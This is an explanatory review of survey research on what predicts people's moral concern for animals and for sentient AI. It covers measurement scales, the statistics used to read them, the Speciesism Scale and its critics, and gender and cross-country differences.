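# Predictors of moral concern for animals and for artificial sentience: what attitude surveys find

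## What the surveys ask and what it means to predict concern

Moral concern means treating a being's interests as mattering for its own sake. For decades, psychologists have measured how much moral concern people have for animals and which people have the most. Since about 2020, a smaller group of researchers has asked the public similar questions about artificial intelligence (AI), especially systems that might be able to feel. These researchers borrowed many of their questionnaires from earlier work on animals and human outgroups, so they can test whether the people who care most about animals also care most about AI.

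A person's moral circle is the set of beings to whom they give moral concern. The image goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. Sentience is the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and suffering. Artificial sentience is sentience in an AI system, real or hypothetical.

Many researchers write "moral consideration" instead of "moral concern", but the two can differ in meaning. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a review of 294 academic works, used "moral consideration" broadly enough to include legal rights and noted that it need not imply intrinsic moral value. For example, someone might want to protect robots only because they think cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other. That person gives robots moral consideration in the broad sense but has no moral concern for them. A survey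 item about protecting robots usually cannot distinguish this person from someone who worries about the robots themselves.

### How researchers measure concern

In the simplest format, respondents agree or disagree with a statement. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has used this format since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) describe as the first nationally representative data on public opinion about sentient AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports that 75% of the 1,232 US adults in the first wave agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect. Only 48% agreed that sentient AIs deserve a place in the moral circle, 37% supported granting them legal rights, and 30% thought the welfare of AIs was one of the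 most important social issues in the world today. Because the same respondents gave all these answers, no single percentage can represent the level of concern for AI.

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, used the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which respondents place each of 30 entities, including relatives, refugees, murderers, dolphins, chickens, apple trees and coral reefs, in one of four zones. The inner circle is for beings that deserve the "highest level of moral concern and standing" and whose treatment the respondent feels personally responsible for. The outer circle is for beings that deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation. The fringes are for minimal concern and no obligation, and a being goes outside the boundary if the respondent finds concern for it "extreme or nonsensical". The zones count 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so totals range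 from 0 to 90. The 117 Americans in the first study averaged 44.

The total mixes how many beings a person cares about with how much the person cares about them. A respondent who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and the other 15 outside scores 45, the same as one who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes, though the two have very different moral outlooks. The original list also contains no AI. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, cut it to 12 entities and added robots, but the total still measures the size of the whole circle, and robots contribute only a small part of it.

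The wording of the zones is also ambiguous. The essay *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* points out that the inner circle combines what a being deserves, what the respondent is obliged to do and what the respondent feels responsible for. It uses two invented characters to show how much belief and conduct can differ. John is vegan, but only because he thinks cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to humans. Mary thinks animals' interests matter but doesn't change what she eats. Animals are therefore in Mary's circle if a survey measures attitudes, but in John's if it measures behaviour.

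Before this scale, researchers mostly used an in-or-out choice in which respondents either circled the entities that belonged in their moral circle or crossed out those that did not. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which people ended up with larger circles when they decided whom to exclude than when they decided whom to include, although the two instructions should give the same answer.

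Other measures use trade-offs to gauge concern. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, had Americans weigh pairs of policies, such as giving America the best hospitals against ending slavery abroad. A parallel set of pairs covered non-human causes. Respondents marked a point on a five-point scale between the two policies, so they did not have to choose one outright. In another item, an evil dictator threatens a group such as chimpanzees or redwood trees, and respondents state how many would have to be at risk before they would die in the group's place. They can also answer "never".

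Donations are closer to actual behaviour because respondents give away real money. Pauketat and Anthis paid each respondent a two-dollar bonus and let them give any part of it to one of five organisations, including Mercy For Animals, the World Wildlife Fund and the Center on Long-Term Risk. A gift to the World Wildlife Fund is little evidence of concern for AI, so the amount given is better read as a sign of concern for non-humans in general.

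### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers can ask how much people value a group on average. In the 2018 short-form study, average scores on the four-zone scale, out of 3, were 2.90 for family and friends, 1.30 for highly sentient animals, 1.05 for plants and 0.46 for villains. Averages for AI tend to be low. *Substratism*, a preprint about bias against minds not made of biological material, reports that people grant AIs little moral concern even when researchers describe the AIs as indistinguishable from humans.

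Researchers can also ask which features of a being raise concern for it. They then compare beings, such as pigs with dogs, or a digital copy of a human brain with a video game character. In *Humans first*, for example, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked whether people put humans before animals because they think humans have richer minds or simply because they favour their own species.

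This report examines differences between respondents in how much they care about animals and about AI. A predictor is any trait, belief or circumstance statistically associated with higher or lower concern. It need not be a cause. Vegans may have stopped eating animals because they cared about them, or may have come to care more after they stopped, and a single survey cannot show which.

Three predictors appear often in these surveys: social dominance orientation, right-wing authoritarianism and speciesism. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups standing above others. A typical item is "Having some groups on top really benefits everybody." Right-wing authoritarianism is a readiness to defer to established authority and convention, combined with hostility toward those who defy them. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, found that both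 correlate positively with speciesism, the practice of giving beings different moral worth because of their species.

Mind perception is how much thinking and feeling a person attributes to another being. It is relevant to two of the questions, how people view different entities and what predicts a person's concern for them. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and on average judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. This average describes how people view ChatGPT relative to other entities. But some respondents surely rated ChatGPT higher than others did, and testing whether they also show more concern for AI would treat mind perception as a predictor.

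### Why a low average settles nothing about predictors

An invented example illustrates the difference. Five people rate their concern for animals and for AI from 0 to 100. The last column contains the same five AI ratings, reassigned to different people.

| Respondent | Animals | AI | AI, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 60 | 2 | 10 |
| Chloe | 70 | 10 | 16 |
| Dev | 80 | 8 | 2 |
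| Eva | 90 | 16 | 8 |
| Average | 70 | 8 | 8 |

In both versions, everyone rates AI at least 44 points below animals. In the first version, people who care more about animals also tend to care more about AI. The reshuffled version has the same averages but lacks this pattern.

The correlation coefficient, written *r*, puts a number on the pattern. It runs from −1 (high on one rating always goes with low on the other) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (the points lie exactly on a rising line). The formula uses each person's distance from the average on both ratings:

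$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

With the original AI ratings, the numerator is 300 and the denominator is about 346, so *r* is .87. With the reshuffled ratings, the numerator is 0, so *r* is also 0. Because the formula first subtracts the averages, *r* does not reflect how far AI scored below animals.

Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance (the spread between people) that the two ratings have in common. For .87 that is about 75%, but real surveys rarely find correlations this high. A correlation of .16 corresponds to under 3% shared variance and one of .40 to 16%, so the second correlation is two and a half times as large but represents more than six times as much shared variance. Squaring also helps readers judge verbal descriptions of a predictor's strength. The 2018 review calls the Moral Expansiveness Scale a potentially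 "powerful predictor" of altruistic decisions, yet in the short-form study the full scale's correlations with the policy choices and the self-sacrifice items were between .24 and .34, or 6 to 12% of the variance.

In a large survey, a statistically significant predictor can still be very weak, because significance depends heavily on the number of respondents. Among the 1,232 people in the first AIMS wave, a correlation of .06 would pass the usual 5% threshold, whereas a correlation of .87 among five people would just miss it.

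The choice of beings in a scale can also affect whether a predictor shows up. In the short-form study, half the respondents completed the 30-entity scale and half a 10-entity version. Economic conservatism correlated −.25 with the long version and only −.08 with the short one. Crimston and colleagues attribute this to the removal of politically divisive entities such as refugees and terrorists, which seems right. A finding like "conservatives have smaller moral circles" therefore depends partly on which entities the scale includes.

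### Reliability, and controlling for other things

Researchers usually average several items into one score, so they need to check whether the items belong together. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises toward 1 as the items correlate more strongly. The customary minimum is .7 to .8. The original 30-entity scale reached .92, but alpha also rises with the number of items. Thirty items with an average correlation of only about .28 would produce that figure, while four such items would reach only about .60.

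A scale with a high alpha can still get different answers from the same people later. When 307 respondents completed the short form twice, five weeks apart, their two scores correlated at .61. Some of the seemingly stable differences between people's scores therefore reflect mood, context or guesswork.

Noise of this kind weakens every correlation involving a scale, so a predictor that appears weak may just be badly measured. Pauketat and Anthis measured how far respondents' friends and family put humans first with a scale whose alpha was .55, and the size of the moral circle with one whose alpha was .80. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, a true correlation of .40 between the two would appear in the data as roughly .27.

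Predictors also overlap, so researchers usually separate their contributions with regression, which estimates an outcome from several predictors at once. The standardised coefficient, β, is the expected difference in the outcome, in standard deviations (a measure of typical spread), between two people who are one standard deviation apart on one predictor and alike on all the others in the model. This is what "controlling for" the others means. Suppose, again with invented figures, that concern for animals correlates .40 with empathy and .30 with time spent with pets, and that empathy and time with pets correlate .50 with each other. With both in the model, β is .33 for empathy and only .13 for time with pets, since much of the link with pets came from empathetic people spending more time with them. The variance explained, *R*², is 17%. Adding the two squared correlations would count the overlap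 twice and give 25%.

When researchers add predictors in steps, any variance that several predictors could explain is attributed to whichever was entered first. Pauketat and Anthis entered demographics first, and these explained 10% of the variance in how much mind respondents expected future AIs to have. Social dominance orientation and identification as a science-fiction fan, entered later as a pair, explained another 8 percentage points. These percentages could have been different if the predictors had been entered in another order.

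Researchers can control only for what they have measured. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared two samples from the 2024 AIMS wave, one nationally representative and one from Prolific, an online panel whose members sign up to answer surveys for pay. The Prolific sample showed less moral concern for AI, averaging 2.51 against 2.94. Its members were also more liberal and had more experience with AI, but all the background variables in the model, including age, income, politics and exposure to AI, together accounted for only about 4% of the gap.

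## The Speciesism Scale: prejudice, ideology and empathy

The Speciesism Scale, a six-item questionnaire, is the most widely used measure of speciesism, or bias against animals. Caviola and colleagues developed it to test whether this bias is a prejudice like racism or sexism, which philosophers have debated since the 1970s. (The substratism scale was later developed to study a similar question about bias against AI.) Their five studies link speciesism to social dominance orientation, low empathy and prejudice against other humans, though the link with prejudice looks much weaker in larger and more varied samples.

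### From 27 items to six

Caviola and colleagues thought that many items in existing questionnaires about animals mixed moral views with factual ones. One item in the older Animal Rights Scale read "Most cosmetics research done on animals is unnecessary and invalid." Someone who considers the research scientifically sound but cruel cannot answer it sensibly. Items about particular practices can also misclassify people. Two people who give animals and humans equal weight can still disagree about an experiment that harms a few animals and saves many lives, because one would accept it on either animals or humans and the other would reject both. An item about that experiment would make the first person look speciesist.

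The researchers consulted experts, including Singer and the philosopher Oscar Horta, and arrived at a pool of 27 items. They recruited 1,108 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then used factor analysis to look for groups of items whose ratings rose and fell together, as they would if a single underlying attitude (a factor) drove them.

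The items fell into two groups. The researchers called the larger one speciesism. The other, which they called ethical vegetarianism, consisted of five items about food, such as whether it is wrong to eat fish. Scores on the two groups correlated at −.35, so they shared only about 12% of their variance. Many people who object to other uses of animals evidently still accept eating them. The researchers dropped the food items.

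The researchers picked ten items from the speciesism group and checked whether a single factor could account for the answers. The fit was too poor because several pairs of items were nearly the same in content, so they removed four items. The remaining six fitted well, both in the original data and in a new sample of 187 people. In five of them, respondents judge whether animals always count for less than humans, whether humans may use animals however they like, and whether it is acceptable to keep animals in circuses, to trade them like possessions and to do medical experiments on them that nobody would do on a human. The sixth proposes basic legal rights for chimpanzees, and disagreement counts as speciesist. The average score was 3.64, slightly below the midpoint, and Cronbach's alpha was .81.

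Some of these choices are open to question. The researchers kept an item about circuses, even though they had used circuses as their own example of a topic where answers can depend on factual beliefs, since a person may approve of circuses only because they believe the animals don't suffer. They removed four items, including one close to the textbook definition of speciesism, that some beings matter more than others just because of their species. That item overlapped too much with the one about animals counting for less. Another item, which gave reducing animal pain the same importance as reducing human pain, was not among the ten, although it was slightly more closely tied to the speciesism factor than two items that were.

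In the second study, 677 people completed the scale and 333 of them completed it again four weeks later. The two sets of scores correlated at .88, far above the .61 for the short moral expansiveness scale over five weeks. Some respondents may have remembered their answers to the six short items, but such a high correlation suggests that mood and guesswork had little effect on the scores.

### Which attitudes go with speciesism

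In the third study, 242 Americans completed the Speciesism Scale and nine other measures. System justification is the tendency to see existing society as fair. Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to revise one's beliefs and consider new possibilities. Empathic concern is warmth and protectiveness toward people in difficulty. The last column shows the correlation after controlling for social dominance orientation.

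| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | Controlling for social dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Social dominance orientation | .42 | |
| Empathic concern | −.46 | −.31 |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| System justification | .25 | .15 |
| Political conservatism | .25 | .07 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −.17 | .05 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | .14 | −.08 |

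Caviola and colleagues divided the usual 5% significance threshold by nine, because each extra test raises the chance of a fluke. The correlations with authoritarianism and open-minded thinking did not meet this stricter threshold.

Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism is a prejudice analogous to sexism, racism and homophobia. It correlates with all three, sharing about 17% of its variance with sexism, 10% with racism and only 3% with homophobia. It shares more, 21%, with empathic concern, which is not a prejudice. Calling something a prejudice also usually implies that it is unjustified, which a correlation cannot show, though they say that they use the term only descriptively.

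Age, education and income had no significant relation to speciesism in this sample. The 14 vegetarians scored 1.77 standard deviations lower than everyone else, a very large difference, but 14 people are too few to estimate it precisely.

### Donations, time and snacks

The last two studies tested whether scores on the scale predicted decisions. In the fourth study, 140 Americans made three separate choices, each time dividing 100 points between two charities. The researchers later donated $100 in proportion to the answers, so respondents were not giving away their own money.

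On average, respondents gave 68 points to a charity for humans and 32 to one for animals. They gave 72 to people with severe mental disabilities and 28 to chimpanzees, and 69 to dogs and 31 to pigs. Beliefs about minds cannot easily explain the preference for disabled people over chimpanzees, because the same respondents rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent (67 against 54 out of 100) and about equally able to suffer (92 against 90).

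Speciesism predicted all three choices after the researchers controlled for demographics, social dominance orientation, empathic concern, several measures of helpfulness, and beliefs about intelligence and suffering. The standardised coefficients had absolute values of .46, .30 and .27 (their published signs are mixed, apparently because of reversed coding). Speciesism explained a further 17% of the variance in the choice between humans and animals, and a further 7% in each of the other two. None of the scale's six items mentions dogs, pigs or disabled people, so it seems to measure some general ranking of species as well as opinions about the practices it names.

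People with higher speciesism scores also tended to think animals were less able to suffer (*r* = −.29). They may value animals less because they think animals feel less, or they may play down animals' feelings to justify valuing them less. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

In the fifth study, 99 students at a British university completed the scale on paper. Each then chose one of two sealed envelopes and wrote feedback on the charity material inside. One envelope was from the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for chimpanzees, and the other was from a charity for homeless people. The 33 students who chose the chimpanzee envelope averaged 2.73 on speciesism, and the other 66 averaged 3.31.

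With the control variables included, each extra point of speciesism multiplied the odds of choosing the homeless charity by 3.43. Odds are the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other. Two thirds of the students chose the homeless charity, which is odds of 2 to 1, and multiplying by 3.43 gives nearly 7 to 1, or a probability of about 87%. (The article's text puts the increase at 195%, but an odds ratio of 3.43 means an increase of 243%.)

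This evidence is weaker than it looks because one of the six items concerns legal rights for chimpanzees, which the charity campaigns for, so the scale and the choice of envelope partly measure the same opinion. The students had also answered that item shortly before choosing an envelope and, as Caviola and colleagues acknowledge, may have wanted to appear consistent.

Unexpectedly, the students who chose the chimpanzees also had lower empathic concern than the others (5.18 against 5.58) and higher social dominance orientation (2.72 against 2.14). The researchers advise caution, because the social dominance scores were heavily skewed and an online pilot with 51 people found no such differences. But the empathy result makes sense if empathic people feel drawn first to humans in trouble. Empathy could then raise concern for animals and still lead people to choose humans when they can help only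 one group.

Finally, each student picked a snack. The 26 who took beef jerky or pork crackling averaged 3.47 on speciesism, and the 72 who took peanuts or rice crackers averaged 2.98. With the control variables included, the difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also did not ask which students were vegetarian.

### A shared preference for hierarchy

The psychologists Kristof Dhont, Gordon Hodson and their colleagues argue that speciesism and ethnic prejudice share a cause. According to their Social Dominance Human-Animal Relations Model, people who prefer some human groups to rank above others, a preference called social dominance orientation, also find it natural for humans to rank above animals, and so justify treating both minorities and animals poorly. If the model is right, ethnic prejudice and speciesism should correlate, and the correlation should shrink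 or disappear among people with equal social dominance orientation.

Dhont and colleagues reported this in several studies in 2014 and 2016, according to Jaeger's *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (2024). In a 2019 study by Jackson, however, a link between speciesism and prejudice remained after the same control. Authoritarianism is the other common explanation in research on prejudice, but Jaeger's 2023 preprint of *Prejudice Across Species Lines* reports that it did not relate to both ethnic prejudice and speciesism in the studies by Dhont and colleagues.

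Caviola and colleagues' third study appears to support the model strikingly, since the correlation between speciesism and racism fell from .32 to .01. The figure comes from the formula for a partial correlation. With *x* for speciesism, *y* for racism and *z* for social dominance orientation, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Speciesism correlated at .32 with racism and at .42 with social dominance orientation, which gives two of the three correlations on the right. For the result to be .01, racism and social dominance orientation must have correlated at about .75 in this sample. The two scales therefore shared more than half their variance, so holding social dominance constant also removed much of the variation in racism. This would happen if a preference for hierarchy caused racism, but also if the two questionnaires partly measured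 the same attitude.

With preference for hierarchy controlled for, speciesism still correlated with sexism (.20) and empathic concern (−.31). Preference for hierarchy is therefore not the only factor involved, even in the data most favourable to the model.

The direction of influence is also uncertain. In Costello and Hodson's rival account, the interspecies model of prejudice, low regard for animals helps produce prejudice against humans. On this account, people who believe in a wide gulf between humans and animals can degrade other humans by likening them to animals, an insult that would have little force if animals ranked higher.

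### The link in larger and more varied samples

Most earlier evidence came from students and online workers in English-speaking countries. Jaeger used two existing surveys with broader samples. The larger was the 2008 round of the European Values Survey, with usable answers from 56,759 people in 46 countries. Respondents named which of 15 listed groups they would not like as neighbours. They also rated how much they agreed that humans were meant to rule over nature, which Jaeger used to measure belief in human supremacy.

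People who did not want neighbours of another race had 28% higher odds of agreeing more strongly with the statement. If half of the people without this prejudice agreed, about 56% of those with it would. After Jaeger controlled for sex, age, education, income, religion and politics, the figure fell to 22%. Jaeger also counted how many marginalised groups, such as immigrants, Jews and drug addicts, each person rejected. An increase of one standard deviation in this count was associated with 14% higher odds, or 12% with the controls.

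Jaeger takes the larger coefficient for racial prejudice as support for comparing speciesism with racism in particular, but the two coefficients are on different scales. The racial measure is a yes-or-no variable, so its coefficient of .244 is for the difference between having the prejudice and not having it. The coefficient of .133 for marginalised groups is for a difference of one standard deviation. Since a yes-or-no variable has a standard deviation of at most .5, the racial coefficient is at most .122 per standard deviation. The data therefore don't support the claim that racism is closer to speciesism than other prejudices are.

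The outcome is also crude, because "nature" includes rivers and forests, and the idea of human rule over it has a long religious history. Religious respondents agreed with that idea more, by almost as much as racially prejudiced respondents did.

The second dataset came from a Dutch panel drawn at random from the population register. It had 1,566 respondents, with an average age of 59, and much better questions about animals, all of them about meat. Jaeger related a five-item measure of prejudice against immigrants to 11 outcomes, including attitudes toward meat from conventional farms, guilt and shame about it, how often people ate meat and whether they would eat a substitute.

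All 11 correlations were in the expected direction but small, from .08 to .22, so prejudice shared between 0.6% and 5% of its variance with each outcome. Eight held after controlling for demographics, religion and politics. In the model for general attitudes toward farmed meat, a one-standard-deviation increase in prejudice was associated with a 0.15-point rise on a seven-point scale. One standard deviation toward the political right was associated with a 0.24-point rise, and being male with a 0.47-point rise.

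These correlations are well below the .32 to .41 that Caviola and colleagues found for racism and sexism, and measurement probably explains part of the difference. Several of the Dutch outcomes were single yes-or-no answers, which are noisy, and respondents had answered the prejudice questions eight months before those about meat. The earlier correlations may also be too high. When people fill in several attitude scales in one sitting, those who want to appear moral can lower their scores on all of them, as Jaeger's preprint points out.

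The link between prejudice against humans and low regard for animals therefore looks real and fairly general within Europe, but weak. Jaeger suggests that prejudice may not be among the most informative predictors of speciesism. Neither survey measured social dominance orientation, so the results support the overlap that Dhont and colleagues describe but do not test their explanation for it.

### Gender, empathy and closeness to animals

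Men scored higher on speciesism than women in Caviola and colleagues' third study, averaging 3.82 against 2.91, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. Similar gaps appear in many countries. Graça, Calheiros and colleagues (2018), in *Why are women less likely to support animal exploitation than men?*, tested whether social dominance orientation and empathy could explain the difference. They surveyed 1,002 Portuguese adults, mostly young and educated, using a speciesism scale by Dhont and colleagues with items such as whether raising farm animals for food is acceptable.

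Their mediation analysis splits the gender gap in speciesism into paths, and the size of each indirect path is the product of its two steps. Men scored higher on social dominance orientation (.24), and social dominance went with more speciesism (.21), so this path comes to about .05. Men scored lower on empathy (−.37), and empathy went with less speciesism (−.14), so this path also comes to about .05. A direct link of .20 between gender and speciesism remained. On these figures, the two traits account for about a third of the gap, in equal parts, provided that they shape views about animals and not the reverse.

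Graça and colleagues ran the same analysis on belief in human supremacy, the abstract view that humans are distinct from animals and superior to them. This time, only the path through social dominance was significant. They suggest that concrete cases of suffering evoke empathy more than abstract claims about rank do. The evidence for this is weak, because without statistical controls empathy correlated almost equally with speciesism (−.21) and with supremacy belief (−.20).

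*Solidarity with Animals* (Amiot and Bastian, 2017) defines solidarity with animals as a sense of belonging, attachment and closeness to them, and measures it with five items such as "I feel a strong bond toward other animals." Among 148 students in Montreal, solidarity strongly predicted lower speciesism (β = −.60), after controls for solidarity with humans and identification with nature. The speciesism measure combined 20 items from older scales, many of them about the use of animals.

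Solidarity with animals had almost no correlation with solidarity with humans (−.02). This counts against the idea that concern for animals and concern for people rise and fall together, but doesn't refute it, since someone can feel little bond with humanity as a whole and still have no prejudice against minorities. But in a further sample of 172 Americans, the links with human prejudice were also modest. Solidarity with animals correlated −.16 with social dominance orientation, −.26 with authoritarianism and −.27 with prejudice against old people. The correlation with racism (−.15) narrowly missed statistical significance, and a correlation with sexism appeared only among women.

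In another sample, of 365 people recruited partly through animal organisations, solidarity with animals correlated .30 with empathic concern and .32 with seeing human qualities in animals. It had almost no correlation (−.05) with seeing human qualities in technology.

Of these 365 people, 162 answered again five months later. Those who had reported more solidarity in the first survey gave more of an imaginary $100 to animal charities instead of human ones (*r* = .27) and were more likely to call themselves animal rights activists (*r* = .26). The delay makes it less likely that a passing mood produced both answers, though more than half of the original group had dropped out.

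Amiot and Bastian also ran an experiment with 86 students. Those who looked at photographs of animals with human-like expressions reported more solidarity with animals (5.08 out of 7) than those who saw the same species in ordinary settings (4.32). The photographs did not change how similar the students said animals were to humans, so it is unclear why solidarity was higher.

### Does the scale measure speciesism?

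In *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism* (August 2026), the psychologist Jared Piazza argues that research with the Speciesism Scale has a basic flaw. He uses Singer's definition of speciesism, which is giving less weight to a being's interests because of its species when the interests are equal, as when a horse and a person would suffer the same amount of pain. Piazza finds that only one of the scale's six items comes close to this: "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." The other five concern approval of using animals, in general or in particular ways.

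People can approve or disapprove of a use of animals for reasons unrelated to equality. For example, someone may think animals matter far less than humans and still find circuses cruel. Piazza also cites a 2021 Spanish study by Suárez-Yera and colleagues, who could not distinguish the Speciesism Scale from the Animal Attitude Scale, a measure of support for using animals, because the two correlated so highly.

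The problem matters most when researchers use speciesism to explain behaviour. If the scale mainly measures support for exploiting animals, a high score doesn't explain why someone supports exploitation. The link with diet may also be partly circular, since eating meat is one use of animals and the scale records approval of others. Caviola and colleagues reduced this overlap by dropping every food item after their factor analysis separated these items from the rest. But general comfort with using animals could still raise a person's speciesism score and lead them to eat meat, even if that person holds no belief about the worth of species.

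Piazza's count of five seems slightly harsh. The item on medical experiments specifies experiments "that we would not perform on any human", so anyone who agrees with it accepts a double standard. Still, the scale's history supports the complaint. The draft included an item closer to the definition of speciesism than any other, but the researchers cut it as statistically redundant and kept items about particular practices.

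As a remedy, Piazza proposes items that compare species directly, such as whether killing whales for food is more wrong than killing sharks. But a respondent with no bias based on species might still rank whales higher because they think whales are more intelligent or closer to extinction.

Piazza was replying to Schenk, Agranov and colleagues (2026), who make the opposite proposal in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*. They agree that researchers now use "speciesism" for several different things, including low moral concern for animals, support for exploiting them and belief in human supremacy, but they want future measures to cover this whole range. A fuller questionnaire would include many species besides the usual pets and farm animals, compare animals with each other as well as with humans, and measure both the worth people give to animals and the practices they support.

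Their main reason is that how people value animals often doesn't match the practices they accept. Many people care about animals but eat them, while others rank humans higher but oppose harmful practices. Some interventions also reduce harmful actions without changing speciesist views. A questionnaire that covered only beliefs about worth or only support for harmful practices would miss people who are speciesist in the other way. Piazza regards this broad usage as "concept creep" and would keep support for exploitation out of the definition, so that researchers can test whether speciesism causes it.

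For research on predictors, Piazza's argument is more convincing, because researchers can study how moral worth and support for exploitation are related only if they measure them separately. The broad questionnaire that Schenk and colleagues describe could allow this if it scored each part separately. A single total would hide the discrepancies that they consider important.

Schenk and colleagues also criticise the kind of item that makes up most of the Speciesism Scale. They would replace questions about laboratories or circuses with questions about principles, such as whether it is wrong to let animals suffer for human gain. These questions avoid disagreements about the facts but do not compare species, so a respondent could accept the principle and still think that human suffering matters a thousand times more than animal suffering.

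### Comparing humans and chimpanzees with equal minds

A purer test of speciesism would compare two beings that differ only in species. The *Humans first* experiments by Caviola and colleagues come close, and Piazza cites them as the most effective attempt so far. In the first, 250 Americans read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans at two levels of ability. Those at the lower level had no self-awareness and could not plan for the future, while those at the higher level had some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and feelings such as guilt. Participants read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all the humans and chimpanzees described could suffer equally.

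Respondents then decided which of two individuals with a fatal disease should get the only dose of medicine. A second experiment, with 253 people, added imaginary chimpanzees whose minds scientists had raised to a normal human level or beyond.

| Human compared with chimpanzee | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the lower level | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| Both at the higher level | 78% | 19% | 3% |
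| Human lower, chimpanzee higher | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Equal minds, including enhanced ones | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Chimpanzee superior, including enhanced ones | 53% | 18% | 29% |

Most people therefore preferred the human when the minds were equal, and about half still did when the chimpanzee's mind was superior. Mental capacity also had some influence, as the share who saved the human rose to 86% when the human was at the higher level and the chimpanzee at the lower. When both patients were chimpanzees, 48% favoured the more capable one, but only 32% did so when both were human. Respondents thus applied a double standard by giving mental capacity more weight in animals than in people.

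To ensure that respondents accepted the premise, the researchers excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' minds lower than those of humans at the same level. The pattern of results was the same with these people included. Some of the remaining respondents may still have imagined that the humans had a finer moral sense or some other hidden advantage.

Schenk and colleagues object that rescue dilemmas make respondents choose between a human and an animal, so respondents cannot treat the two equally. That objection does not apply to these experiments, because respondents could answer that saving either one was equally right, and about a fifth to a quarter did so when the minds were equal. Schenk and colleagues also object, more convincingly, that everyday life seldom forces people to sacrifice an animal for a human, and that many people extend concern to both.

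In the same experiments, people who scored higher on the six-item scale were more likely to save the human in every comparison between species. They were also more likely to prefer the more capable of two chimpanzees, but showed no such tendency with two humans. The scale therefore predicts bias even in a setting where nobody is using animals. Piazza may be right that it mostly measures support for exploitation, but people who score high on it also tend to be speciesist in Singer's sense.

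Later experiments in the same paper raise a harder problem for the comparison with racism. Many respondents thought that members of any species should put their own kind first, so that a non-human would be right to save another of its kind before a human. They see species membership as something like family, a bond that creates special duties. Others thought that humans are worth more, whoever is choosing. Both groups would save the human and would probably agree that humans come first, so the rescue dilemmas and the six items can't distinguish them, but asking what the non-human ought to do can.

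## Gender, diet and society: surveys across countries

The gender gap in speciesism reported so far comes from American and Portuguese respondents. Researchers who have asked people in many countries the same questions find that women usually show more concern for animals than men do, though the size of the gap varies a lot. They have also compared whole societies, which is much harder to do reliably.

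### Twenty items in 22 countries

In *Animal Welfare Attitudes*, Randler, Adan and colleagues (2021) analysed a 2016 survey of 7,914 university students in 22 countries. The students completed the short version of the Composite Respect for Animals Scale, whose 20 items cover topics including the use of animals for food, clothing and research. They rated each item from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). The researchers reverse-scored seven items so that higher scores always meant more favourable attitudes to animals, then averaged all 20. The overall average was 3.51 (standard deviation 0.59).

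The scale measures more than moral concern. One item reads "I would like to be a veterinarian", which a student of law or engineering might reject without caring any less about animals.

Diet was the strongest predictor, explaining 11% of the variance in scores, followed by country with 10% and gender with 4%. Each figure is a partial eta squared, the share of variance a predictor explains after setting aside what the others explain. Age explained none of the variance, but most of the students were close in age. Vegans scored highest and omnivores lowest. Pescatarians, who eat fish but no other meat, did not differ significantly from vegetarians.

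The link with diet is partly circular, because the scale asks about using animals for food. With diet, country and age held constant, women averaged 3.89 and men 3.66, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. But women are more often vegetarian, and if some are vegetarian because they care about animals, controlling for diet removes part of the gender gap the researchers wanted to measure.

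The 10% for country is hard to interpret. Average scores ranged from 3.02 in Iran to 3.87 in Colombia, but two samples from India also differed widely. Students who answered in Hindi averaged 3.68, the fifth highest of 24 samples, while those who answered in English averaged 3.38, the nineteenth highest. Language, university or type of student must explain that difference, and could also explain many of the differences between countries.

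### Whether the scores are comparable

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers usually test for it with a model of how a person's attitude produces an answer to one item:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the answer, η is the person's attitude, λ is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, τ is the item's starting level and ε is noise. Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in every country. Metric invariance means that λ is also the same in every country, so researchers can compare correlations. To compare averages, they need scalar invariance, which means that τ is the same too. For example, if a translator chooses a milder word for "wrong", people may score half a point higher on an item that calls something wrong. That raises τ and the country's average,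 even if people there don't care more about animals.

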